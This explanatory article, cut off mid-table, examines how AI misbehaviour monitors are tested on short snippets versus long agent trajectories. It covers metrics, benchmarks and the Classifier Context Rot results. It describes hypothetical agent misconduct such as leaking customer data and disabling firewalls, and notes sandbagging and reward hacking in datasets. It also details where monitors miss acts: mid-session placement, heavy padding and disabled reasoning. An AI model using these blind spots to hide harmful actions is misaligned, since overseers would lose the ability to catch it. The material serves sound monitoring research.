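# Short Snippets and Full Agent Trajectories in Testing Misbehaviour Monitors

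## What a monitor reads and how its performance is scored

A misbehaviour monitor is an AI model that reads the record of another AI model's actions and judges whether that model misbehaved. The monitored models are usually agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, for instance by running commands, editing files or calling web services. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already run monitors while they train, test and deploy AI systems, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings.

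Researchers measure how much misbehaviour a monitor misses by testing it on records where they already know whether misbehaviour occurred. Most of these records are short, but real agent sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is the unit in which models read text, about three quarters of an English word). A monitor that scores well on the test may therefore not do as well on real sessions.

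A step is one action by an agent together with its result, such as a command and the output it printed. A trajectory is the complete record of a run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, describes a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read full trajectories, including the agent's written-out reasoning.

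OpenAI's newer arrangement, published on October 29, 2026, splits the reading between two AI systems. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the wider transcripts and reconstructs what happened. Monitors in use today therefore read both short stretches and long records, so a test at one length covers only part of their work.

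### One session, two tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair the export function of its web shop. The instructions at the top of the session say that customer records must stay on the company's own machines. The agent works for 200 steps, reading files, changing code and running tests. At step 140, without being asked, it sends a file of customer records to an address outside the company. The other 199 steps are ordinary work. For simplicity, assume each step is 1,000 tokens long.

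A researcher can make two tests from this session. One uses a snippet, a short piece of the trajectory centred on the act to be judged, which here is only step 140. The other uses the whole trajectory. The act and the right answer are the same in both tests, but much else differs.

| | Step 140 alone | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 1,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Share of the text that is incriminating | 100% | 0.5% |
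| Context for judging the act | None | The instructions and 199 other steps |

If a monitor catches the leak in the snippet but misses it in the session, that result alone is not enough to tell which of these changes caused the miss. The effects of length and share are especially hard to separate, because adding innocent text affects both at once.

Context can make the same action look innocent or harmful. A monitor that reads only step 140 cannot tell whether the outside address belongs to a business partner who is supposed to receive the file, and it cannot see the rule against letting customer records leave. If one line of the instructions were changed to permit the transfer, the same snippet would record an innocent act. The whole session is harder to search, but it gives the monitor more evidence. A test writer can reduce this difference by copying the instructions into the snippet,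 but must already know which part of the session matters.

### Suspicion scores and the two kinds of error

Many monitors output a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 100. The people who run the monitor choose a threshold, and the monitor flags every record whose score passes it. Suppose step 140 alone scores 90 and the whole session scores 60. The monitor flags both if the threshold is 50, but misses the session if it is 70. A test that counts only flags would therefore show no effect of length at the first threshold and a complete failure at the second, even though the scores are the same.

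Other monitors answer only yes or no. The wording of the prompt then largely serves as the threshold, since a more suspicious instruction produces more flags. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), a study of monitors reading coding sessions, adjusted the prompt slightly from model to model so that each model flagged fewer than 2% of innocent transcripts.

A flag is a request for a closer look. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitor that covers customers' agents, warns that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and that the monitor can miss problems as well as flag legitimate activity. Each of those errors has its own rate:

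- **Recall** is the number of misbehaving records that the monitor flags, divided by the number of all misbehaving records.
- **Miss rate** is the number of misbehaving records that the monitor passes over, divided by the same total. It equals one minus recall.
- **False positive rate** is the number of innocent records that the monitor flags, divided by the number of all innocent records.

Recall means little on its own because a monitor can reach 100% by flagging everything. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that came close to doing this. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, they built 1,505 pairs of records, each containing a misbehaving response and an innocent one to the same request, and gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, extra training as a monitor. One version, trained on insecure code, cut its miss rate on that kind of record from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate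 of 3%. Another, trained on answers that bend to a hint or a bias in the question, missed very little in almost every category, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the innocent records. Both versions look good if judged by recall, but only the one trained on code could serve as a monitor, and only for insecure code, because it missed 86% of the misbehaviour on coding tasks where the fault was exploiting a loophole in the assignment.

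Yang and colleagues found a milder form of the same trade-off across the 22 models they tested without extra training. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54), so some models could still do better than others on both measures.

When a monitor reads millions of sessions, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If 1,000 of ten million sessions contained real misbehaviour, a monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 980 of them, along with about 100,000 innocent sessions. Only about one flag in a hundred would be worth a reviewer's time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity.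 Many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. The alert count implies a false positive rate below one in 10,000 at that severity, and a system of this size needs a rate about that low if people are to read the alerts.

The same system's recall is unknown. OpenAI said that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others. But calculating recall requires counting the misbehaving sessions that both the employees and the monitor missed, which nobody can do. This is the main reason for testing monitors on records in which a researcher has planted misbehaviour.

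The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a monitor flags something. The first layer of OpenAI's newer system consists of probes, small classifiers that examine the agent's internal activity instead of the transcript. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms because later layers check the flagged cases. A monitor whose flags go straight to a human or stop the agent mid-task needs a stricter threshold.

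Comparing snippets with whole sessions requires a false positive rate for each recall figure, measured at the same length. A monitor that flagged long sessions more often, whether or not they contained misbehaviour, would have higher recall on them without being any better at distinguishing misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour.

### Eighteen points or ten times

Suppose a monitor flags 98 of 100 snippets like step 140, and 80 of the 100 full sessions they came from, with the same false positive rate at both lengths. Recall falls by 18 percentage points, from 98% to 80%, while the miss rate increases tenfold, from 2% to 20%. Both descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions. Neither the 18-point drop nor the tenfold increase determines the other, as some further invented cases show.

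| Recall on snippets | Recall on full sessions | Fall in recall | Rise in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 18 points | 2% to 20% (10 times) |
| 60% | 42% | 18 points | 40% to 58% (1.45 times) |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points | 0.1% to 1% (10 times) |

The difference in points is the useful figure for estimating total harm. If 1,000 sessions leak customer data, a fall of 18 points means the monitor misses 180 more, whatever the starting level. In the last row of the table, misses also rise tenfold, but that adds only nine missed sessions.

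The ratio is more useful to someone who has already relied on the short test. A company may have accepted a 2% miss rate and given its agents access to customer records on that basis. If the true miss rate in full sessions is 20%, the monitor misses leaks ten times as often as the company planned for, which is easy to overlook when recall is described as "still 80%".

Ratios of miss rates are unreliable, though, when the monitor misses few snippets. Two misses in 100 snippets give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7% for the true miss rate. If the monitor misses 20% of full sessions, the "tenfold" rise could be anywhere from roughly threefold to eightyfold, even before allowing for error in the 20%. If it misses no snippets, the ratio is undefined. Readers can calculate whichever figure they need if a paper reports the raw counts.

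### The needle in a haystack and "context rot"

The idea of planting something short in a long text predates its use in testing monitors. In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt tried it on GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model that could take in 128,000 tokens at once. Kamradt filled the input with essays by the investor Paul Graham, inserted an unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and asked the model to retrieve it. Another copy of GPT-4 graded the answers. The slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show a grid of 15 input lengths by 15 positions in the document. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* reported that retrieval worsened above 73,000 tokens when the sentence was in the first half of the document but not at the very start. When the sentence was at the very start, the model found it at any length. This design, with the sentence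 as the needle and the essays as the haystack, became a standard test of long inputs.

Later models scored almost perfectly on it, which encouraged the belief that length no longer mattered, but users had doubts. On June 18, Willison (2025) quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who proposed the name "context rot" for the way a model's output worsens as its input fills with distractions and dead ends. The commenter said this began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5.

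A month later, Chroma used the name as the title of a systematic study, *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma works on retrieval, which means selecting the relevant text before a model sees it, so it has a commercial interest in short inputs, but its experiments are careful. They covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Because long tasks are often also harder, Chroma kept the question and the needle fixed in the needle experiments and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around them.

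Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. Tests like Kamradt's are easy in this respect because the question nearly repeats the needle. A monitor has a much harder task because its prompt describes harm in general terms, and it has to connect that description with one particular command at step 140. Distractors, which are sentences on the needle's topic that do not answer the question, also lowered performance, and four lowered it more than one did. In the web-shop session, legitimate uploads and calls to outside services might act as distractors. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in Kamradt's test.

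Another of Chroma's experiments resembles the two tests of the web-shop session. The team asked each of 306 questions about long chat histories twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates needed to answer, although they were there.

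Even when the models only had to copy a list of up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word among them, they made more mistakes as the list grew. The output grew along with the input, so this is weaker evidence about reading alone.

These results apply only partly to monitors. The text the team removed from the chat histories was irrelevant to the answer, whereas cutting step 140 out of its session also removes the rule that makes the act wrong. The classic needle test always contains a needle, so it can't measure a false positive rate, although most of the sessions a working monitor reads contain no misbehaviour. Chroma did not explain why performance declines, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. In May 2026 *Classifier Context Rot* applied the design to monitors and found that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 also miss dangerous actions more often in longer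 transcripts.

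## How long test records are compared with real agent sessions

In several public tests, the average record is shorter than a single step of the imagined 200,000-token web-shop session. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. R-Judge has 564 records averaging 470 tokens, or about 350 words. ASSEBench has a safety part with 1,476 records, also averaging 470 tokens, and a security part with 817 records averaging 780. Li and colleagues built their own dataset, also called ATBench, partly because they thought earlier records were too short and simple. It has 1,000 records averaging 3,950 tokens.

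ATBench's records are longer than R-Judge's mostly because ATBench's turns are longer, at about 440 tokens each compared with 90. The number of turns differs less, averaging nine per record in ATBench and five in R-Judge. R-Judge contains roughly 265,000 tokens in total, not much more than the one web-shop session.

SHADE-Arena has longer records. Its agents work on an ordinary task and, in misbehaving runs, a hidden side task as well. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 45% of its SHADE-Arena records exceeded 24,000 tokens, which puts the median a little below that. In four other test environments, no more than 5% of records were that long.

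METR's MALT has the most runs of these datasets, with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most show no misbehaviour or are presumed to show none. In 1,505 of them, METR had prompted the model to misbehave, mainly by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Another 171 contain unprompted misbehaviour or other notable conduct, including 103 cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to score well. METR's announcement gives no distribution of transcript lengths, but anyone could calculate one for the 7,179 public transcripts. METR gives its own monitors the transcripts in chunks, repeating the first five messages each time to show what the task was.

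### How long real sessions are

Collections of agent runs for training new models give some idea of how long agent sessions ordinarily are. The coding trajectories in *TrajLong* (2026) average 82,590 tokens and the search trajectories 65,910. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 runs in which agents develop research proposals, averages 78,792 tokens and about 104 tool calls per run.

According to *Classifier Context Rot*, the coding transcripts that monitors have to classify often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000.

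In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed an even longer run. It came from the CRUX initiative, which gives an agent a brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and asks it for a finished manuscript. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times to handle parts of the work. The agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents. That is an average of nearly 150,000 tokens per launch, so even one sub-agent's share was usually far longer than a benchmark record.

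The table shows how many average records would fit into a long coding session and into the CRUX run.

| Dataset | Average tokens per record | Records in a 500,000-token session | Records in a 13-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, and ASSEBench (safety) | 470 | 1,060 | 27,700 |
| ASSEBench (security) | 780 | 640 | 16,700 |
| ATBench | 3,950 | 127 | 3,290 |
| SHADE-Arena | just under 24,000 (median) | 21 | 540 |
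| *TrajLong* (search) | 65,910 | 7.6 | 197 |
| *IdeaTrail* | 78,792 | 6.3 | 165 |
| *TrajLong* (code) | 82,590 | 6.1 | 157 |

The ratio of 127 for ATBench compares its average record with a long session, because the session length comes from the phrase "often exceed" and is not an average. If the training collections are typical, an ordinary agent run is 17 to 21 times as long as an ATBench record. These collections may understate the length of real runs, because they can leave out the longest ones. The 13-million-token run is an extreme case, and a monitor with a one-million-token window could not read it all at once.

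Counting methods differ as well. *IdeaTrail*'s average rises from 78,792 to 116,226 tokens if the count includes the formatting and other data stored with each message. This difference hardly matters when one record is a hundred times as long as another, but it could matter when comparing *IdeaTrail* with SHADE-Arena, for example. The CRUX figure covers what the agents generated, so the complete record, including what their tools returned, is probably longer.

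### Why test records are short

A language model planned each scenario in ATBench, choosing the user's request, the tools, the point where the risk appears and the outcome. Other components then wrote the request, the tool calls, the tools' replies and the agent's responses, so no agent carried out the tasks. This method makes it easy to cover many kinds of harm, and it let Li and colleagues build safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario.

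Having a model invent the tool replies also tends to keep records short. In real runs, much of the text is material the agent reads, such as files and command output. *TrajLong* gives a rough idea of the proportions. It trains the model to produce only 22.5% of the tokens in the coding trajectories and 9.8% in the search ones, and uses the rest as context. A model inventing a tool's reply is unlikely to write thousands of lines that don't matter to the story. Three raters gave a sample of ATBench records 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but they were judging whether the requests, tools, replies and risks were plausible, so the score is weak evidence about length. Li and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the records have the same distribution as real agent traces.

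R-Judge's records come from real interactions and are among the shortest, so synthetic generation can't fully explain why test records are short. R-Judge dates from 2024, when agents could do much less in one session.

Labelling is another reason test records are short. Five reviewers checked all of ATBench, with two people on each record and a third to settle disagreements. They read about eight million tokens in total. If each record had been 500,000 tokens long, they would have had to read a billion.

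For the SHADE-Arena human baselines, three annotators with a coding background read each transcript, took notes and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 100, according to *Think Fast* (2026). They reported spending an average of 103 minutes per transcript, with a range from 20 minutes to nearly six hours. If reading time grew in proportion to length, one 500,000-token session would take a single annotator roughly 35 hours.

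METR dealt with this by reviewing only part of MALT. Contractors and staff checked 2,690 transcripts, including every one labelled for misbehaviour or other notable conduct. METR presumes the other 8,229 contain no such conduct, and expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of them, or some 490 transcripts. That is nearly three times the number of unprompted examples in the whole dataset, so METR reports its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

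A researcher who knows which step is bad can save most of this effort by extracting that step, as with step 140 of the web-shop session. A deployed monitor doesn't have that information, so it has to examine the whole session. Pilditch and colleagues worked similarly when they sorted the CRUX agent's work by type of activity. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, reading up to three outputs on either side for context. The 580 outputs made up only 11% of the tokens in the run.

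Some tests lose their long records at a later stage. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* removed every prompt above 24,000 tokens in one experiment that used a Kimi model as the monitor. This took out 676 of 1,500 SHADE-Arena records, nearly half. The removed records were almost evenly split between innocent and misbehaving ones, so the balance of the test barely changed. But the paper says that the long records are likely harder than average and that leaving them out inflates the monitors' scores.

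### What "long-horizon" means at 4,000 tokens

Li and colleagues describe ATBench as a benchmark of long-horizon tool use, although its average record would fit on a few printed pages. They use "long-horizon" mainly to describe how events depend on each other. In some records, for example, a permission given early becomes dangerous only several turns later. They argue that these dependencies reflect realistic agent behaviour better than adding turns would.

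That is a reasonable use of the term, but others use it to describe the amount of work. *IdeaTrail* calls its runs of 79,000 tokens long-horizon, and Pilditch and colleagues use the same term for the CRUX run. The lengths differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A good result on a "long-horizon" benchmark may therefore show that a monitor can connect two distant turns, without showing that it can find one bad turn among thousands.

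### Short records can be hard

ATBench is difficult for strong models in spite of its length. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, at 76.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged records that really are misbehaving:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4's precision on ATBench was 68.5% and its recall 87.1%, which gives an F1 of about 77%. That is only about 11 points higher than the 66% a monitor would get by flagging every record, because about half of the records are unsafe.

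F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes. On 497 unsafe and 503 safe records, GPT-5.4's figures imply a false positive rate of about 40%, so its main problem was flagging safe records as unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same F1, 75.0%, but its false positive rate was about 23% and its recall was 73.8%. Neither monitor could screen millions of sessions at those settings.

Models do worse on ATBench than on R-Judge. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 90.8% of the records in R-Judge and 69.0% of those in ATBench. ATBench's records are about eight times as long as R-Judge's, but they also involve far more tools, a wider range of harms, and risks that take effect late, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to length.

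Li and colleagues looked separately at ATBench records with long contexts and delayed risks. GPT-5.4 flagged 96% of these, compared with 84.6% of all unsafe records in the same analysis, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78%, compared with 71.3%. Some weaker models did worse on the long records. Qwen3.5-4B caught 6% of them, compared with 20.7% of all unsafe records. Length was therefore not the obstacle for the two stronger models in this test, although "long" here is relative to an average of about 4,000 tokens. The long group also appears to contain only unsafe records, since a guard model that almost never flags anything scored zero on it. A model that just flagged long records more readily, whether or not they were unsafe, would therefore also score well.

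On MALT, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking at a false positive rate of 5%, and GPT-5 was the strongest overall. GPT-5.4 had the same recall on ATBench but about eight times the false positive rate. The monitors on MALT distinguished bad transcripts from good ones more accurately, even though MALT's transcripts record real agents at work and are almost certainly much longer than ATBench's. Reading the transcripts in chunks may have helped them, and reward hacking may be easier to recognise than ATBench's mixture of medical, financial and privacy harms.

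Results by transcript length would help to separate these explanations, but METR's announcement does not include them for MALT. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a broader study of monitoring, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected, but it gives no monitor results by transcript length.

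## The same act in a short and a long transcript

In May 2026 Sam Martin and Fabien Roger published *Classifier Context Rot*, a direct test of how innocent text around a harmful act changes a monitor's recall. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is run by the company that makes Claude. The paper's main result is that three leading models missed subtly dangerous acts 2 to 30 times as often when the acts came after 800,000 tokens of innocent activity.

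Unlike the web-shop snippet, the short records in the main test were complete transcripts. The long versions contained these transcripts whole, along with a great deal of unrelated text, so the monitor had the same evidence at both lengths.

### Two ways to make a long transcript

Both constructions take their innocent text from clean sessions from one author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the text includes the files, command output and dead ends of ordinary agent work.

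In the first construction, Martin and Roger inserted a harmful command into one of the agent's tool calls in a clean session. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. They describe these acts as obvious and put the same acts into short and long sessions. They added the command after the session had ended, so the rest of the session neither leads up to it nor refers to it.

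The second construction starts from MonitorBench, a set of transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. In the transcripts used here, the agent maliciously disables a firewall. Martin and Roger added clean sessions before these transcripts, or both before and after them. The original text around the act is unchanged, so the monitor can still compare the act with the task the agent had at the time.

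Each construction is artificial in its own way. An inserted command has no connection with the work around it, which may make it easier to spot. Chroma's needle tests partly support this. Models did better with needles on an unrelated topic when the haystack was made of essays, but the topic hardly mattered when it was made of research papers. A padded MonitorBench transcript switches abruptly from one project to another. The switch might lead a monitor to look more closely, or the monitor might pass over the firewall as one more job in a long list. Recall fell with both constructions, so neither peculiarity is likely to explain the whole fall.

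### The monitors and the question they answered

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Martin and Roger ran them at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

The prompt resembles one that Anthropic uses for automated monitoring after the fact. It first introduces a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant and lists the kinds of harm to flag, including sabotage, deception, weakened security and interference with oversight. The monitor has to decide whether the dialogue contains or enables any of them. The transcript comes next, followed by guidance to be suspicious but balanced and not to flag certain legitimate activities. The monitor has to begin its reply with "true" or "false".

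That last requirement matters more in a long transcript. A monitor with reasoning turned off must give its verdict in the first word of its reply, right after reading up to 800,000 tokens, whereas one with reasoning turned on can review the transcript first.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a monitor missed the firewall change or noticed and excused it, since the monitor would answer "false" either way.

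Martin and Roger kept every model's false positive rate on clean transcripts below 2% but did not measure it precisely, so a model with higher recall might just flag more transcripts overall. They therefore trust comparisons of the same model across transcript lengths more than comparisons between models.

### How many more acts the monitors missed

Some harmful acts got past every model when 800,000 tokens of benign work preceded the MonitorBench transcripts. Misses increased twofold to thirtyfold.

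A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so these ratios also limit how high the monitors' miss rates could have been on the original short transcripts. A monitor whose miss rate rose thirtyfold missed at most 3.3% of the acts in those transcripts, while one whose miss rate doubled could have missed up to half. The starting rates in this table are invented to show that the same ratio can represent increases of very different sizes.

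| Misses on the short transcripts | Misses if they double | Misses if they rise thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 30% |
| 3% | 6% | 90% |
| 10% | 20% | Impossible |
| 40% | 80% | Impossible |

A thirtyfold rise in the miss rate could therefore leave a monitor missing one act in ten or nine in ten, depending on the starting rate. The highest ratios are also the least certain, because their baselines contain very few misses.

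All three models also detected the obvious inserted commands much less reliably in long sessions than in short ones, and none caught every command at the longer length. Disabling a firewall is sometimes part of a legitimate job, so a monitor could see it and judge it acceptable, perhaps more readily after hours of harmless work. A command that sends the user's data to a stranger for no reason connected with the task is harder to excuse. Martin and Roger also report that the models could identify the inserted commands when the transcript stopped immediately after them. The models could evidently recognise such commands as harmful, which suggests that they often failed to notice them in the full transcripts.

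A monitor is more likely to miss a harmful act late in a long session than the same act in a short one.

### Where in the transcript the act stands

The monitors found the inserted command least often when it was in the middle of the long session. Its position affected detection more for a model that was not using extended thinking, where a model reasons at length before answering.

The most severe result comes from MonitorBench transcripts padded with 500,000 tokens before the original transcript and 100,000 after it. The monitor without extended thinking caught only 5% of the acts in these. It may also have flagged almost 2% of innocent transcripts, so a flag was very weak evidence that a transcript was harmful. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also lost recall, but far less.

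The act in that test came about five-sixths of the way through the text. So "the middle" covers more than the exact centre, and an act can be in a bad position even that late.

Padding only in front and padding on both sides correspond to two ways of using a monitor. A monitor that checks the web-shop agent as it works would read steps 1 to 140, with the leak at the end of its input. A monitor that checks the finished session would also read the 60 steps, or 60,000 tokens, after the leak. Tests with padding only in front resemble the first case. The prompt in *Classifier Context Rot* comes from monitoring after the fact, so it is modelled on the second. For that use, the headline figure of 2 to 30 times may be too favourable, since it comes from transcripts with nothing added after the act.

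Neither of the earlier needle tests found this pattern. Chroma saw no notable effect of position, and Kamradt found trouble in the first half of the document. The three tests used different tasks, models and lengths, so the middle may not be the weak point of a new monitor. A test that places every act at the end would not show whether the monitor is weaker in the middle.

### What more reasoning changes

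More reasoning usually raised recall, and the difference could be large, as it was with padding on both sides. Martin and Roger found two exceptions, which have different explanations.

Opus 4.6 did not reason more when given a larger reasoning allowance, so raising the setting could not show whether more reasoning would have helped. An operator who raises the setting should check that the monitor's reasoning gets longer.

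A larger reasoning allowance did not improve GPT-5.4's recall on MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front. One possible explanation is that extra reasoning can only help with what the model picks up from the transcript. If the model never returns to the firewall change, it may spend the extra reasoning on harmless parts of the session. The recall figures alone can't confirm this.

Reasoning also helped more on long transcripts. Under padding, Opus 4.6 lost much less recall with extended thinking than without it. A company that compared the two settings only on short records could conclude that reasoning was hardly worth the money, turn it off, and then lose most of the monitor's recall on the longest sessions. Turning it off would save little anyway when the monitor has to read hundreds of thousands of tokens and might write only a few thousand.

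Martin and Roger tried remedies including reasoning, reminders in the transcript, repeated checks during the session and extra training, but none removed the problem.

### Do short tests overstate performance?

*Classifier Context Rot* concludes that evaluations which ignore long transcripts are likely to overestimate how well monitors perform. The evidence for this is strong for the acts and models in the study. Recall fell for all three models with both constructions, even though the prompt and the harmful act were unchanged and the original evidence was still in the transcript. Extending the conclusion to monitors in general requires more assumptions.

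The weakest point is the false positive rate. "Below 2%" leaves room for the rate to change with length, and a monitor that flags long transcripts less readily will miss more harmful ones even if it distinguishes them from innocent ones just as well as before. Suppose the monitor's yes-or-no answers depend on an underlying suspicion score, which follows bell curves of equal width for innocent and harmful transcripts, and that the distance between the curves doesn't change with length. On short transcripts, the monitor flags 98% of the harmful ones and just under 2% of the innocent ones. If it flags only 0.2% of the innocent ones on long transcripts, its recall there would drop to about 89%, and the share of harmful transcripts it misses would rise from 2% to 11%.

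Increased caution could therefore explain part of the reported range, but the fall to 5% recall is much harder to explain this way. To fall that far from 98% in the same calculation, a monitor would have to become so cautious that it flagged fewer than one innocent transcript in 100 million.

A company that uses the monitor unchanged will miss the same acts whether the monitor overlooks them or is too cautious to flag them. A more suspicious prompt would correct excessive caution but would do much less for a monitor that had overlooked the act. If the monitors also flagged long innocent transcripts more often than short ones, their ability to tell misbehaviour from innocent behaviour fell by more than the recall figures suggest.

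The second limitation is the narrow range of material. The padding came from one person's coding sessions, and the harmful acts were of three kinds: disabling a firewall, sending data out, and running a downloaded script. A thousand transcripts padded from the same few sessions would not be a thousand independent tests. If one session were full of legitimate uploads, it would affect every transcript that included it.

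Evidence from a related kind of model makes it less likely that the fall depends on this particular padding. *LongGuard* (2026) tested six safety classifiers, small models that label text as safe or unsafe, on harmful passages hidden in three kinds of filler. When the text was made 128 times as long, average recall fell by 41 percentage points with chat conversations as filler, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese encyclopedia articles. The paper attributes the fall to the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text. These classifiers are much weaker than GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, and they were tested on harmful text, so the figures themselves don't carry over to agent monitors.

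Monitors can also differ widely in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could detect when one customer's data had affected another's answer. Each model received two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them. When the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, two models lost up to 39 points of accuracy, while the other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would lose accuracy. The five good results do not contradict *Classifier Context Rot*, because 64 turns is a modest length and the models had a rule specifying exactly what to check. But they do show why an operator can't apply a miss ratio measured on one monitor to another.

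A third limitation is that every harmful act in *Classifier Context Rot* occupied a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger suggest that harm spread over a whole session could be even harder for monitors to detect, but they did not test this.

How much a short test overstates a monitor's performance in practice also depends on how long real sessions are. Few may approach 800,000 tokens; the coding runs in *TrajLong* average about 83,000. Suppose a company's monitor misses 2% of harmful acts in sessions of 80,000 tokens and 20% in sessions of 800,000, and one session in ten is the longer kind. If every session were equally likely to contain a harmful act, the overall miss rate would be 3.8%, nearly double the 2% found by testing only the shorter sessions.

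But a longer session gives an agent more opportunities to do something harmful. In this example, long sessions make up a tenth of all sessions but contain 53% of the tokens. If harmful acts were spread evenly over the tokens, just over half would occur in long sessions, and the overall miss rate would be about 11.5%. A few very long sessions can therefore account for most of what a monitor misses, so counting sessions understates their importance.

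### Evidence from later models

The three models in *Classifier Context Rot* now have successors, which may handle long transcripts better. The closest measurements on newer models come from October 2026 and use a different design. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. They cut each session off before the objection and asked a monitor to identify the decision the user most needed to confirm and cite one or two passages as evidence.

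The monitor cited at least one of the right passages in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third, averaged over GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The median length was about 9,500 tokens in the first group and 86,000 in the second, and the longest session had almost 327,000.

Sun and colleagues also tested the same three models on software in which they had planted five changes. Each change broke a behaviour described in the documentation, but the existing tests still passed. The models' average score for locating the altered code, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.557 for the smallest third of the inputs to 0.429 for the largest. Every input had five planted changes, so the larger inputs contained more ordinary code for each change the monitor had to find.

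Neither comparison shows the effect of length alone, because the short and long groups contain different cases. Long coding sessions may involve more complicated work and more debatable decisions. They also contain more passages to choose from, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Each group has only 33 or 34 sessions. In the worst case, where all three models succeeded and failed on the same sessions, the drop from 67% to 42% is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

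The task also differs from misbehaviour monitoring. Every session contained a decision worth raising, and the monitor's prompt stated this. A monitor therefore could not fail by labelling the session harmless, which is how the monitors failed in May. Many of the decisions were also reasonable, but the user still deserved to hear about them.

The newer models still had to do something that is part of any monitor's job, which is to find the few passages that matter in a long record. They were worse at it in the longer sessions, whose median length was about a tenth of the 800,000 tokens that Martin and Roger added.

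## Whether the cause is length itself or the small share of incriminating text

Padding a transcript could make a monitor miss a harmful act for two reasons. Padding dilutes the act, which becomes a smaller share of the text and may be harder to pick out from the innocent material. Padding also makes the transcript longer, and the monitor may handle very long inputs worse whatever they contain, for instance because most of its training texts were shorter.

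Ordinary padding cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the incriminating text's small share, because doubling the length of the record around a fixed incriminating passage always halves that passage's share. *Classifier Context Rot* added padding this way, so either cause could explain its results at 800,000 tokens.

The two causes would lead to different failures, though. Suppose the web-shop agent leaked a file at every tenth step, so leaks made up 10% of the session. If only dilution mattered, the monitor should catch these leaks about as easily as one leak in a session of 10,000 tokens. If absolute length mattered, it could miss even an agent that misbehaved throughout.

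### How innocent text can drown out a needle

Language models combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. The model gives each token a relevance score, turns the scores into positive weights, and divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one. In a longer text, more positions share that same total (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

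A token with score *s* has weight e^*s*. Suppose one relevant token scores 8, which gives it a weight of about 2,981, and *n* irrelevant tokens score 0, which gives them a weight of 1 each. The relevant token then receives this fraction of the attention:

e^8 / (e^8 + *n*)

| Irrelevant tokens (*n*) | Attention on the relevant token | Score it would need to keep 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
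| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
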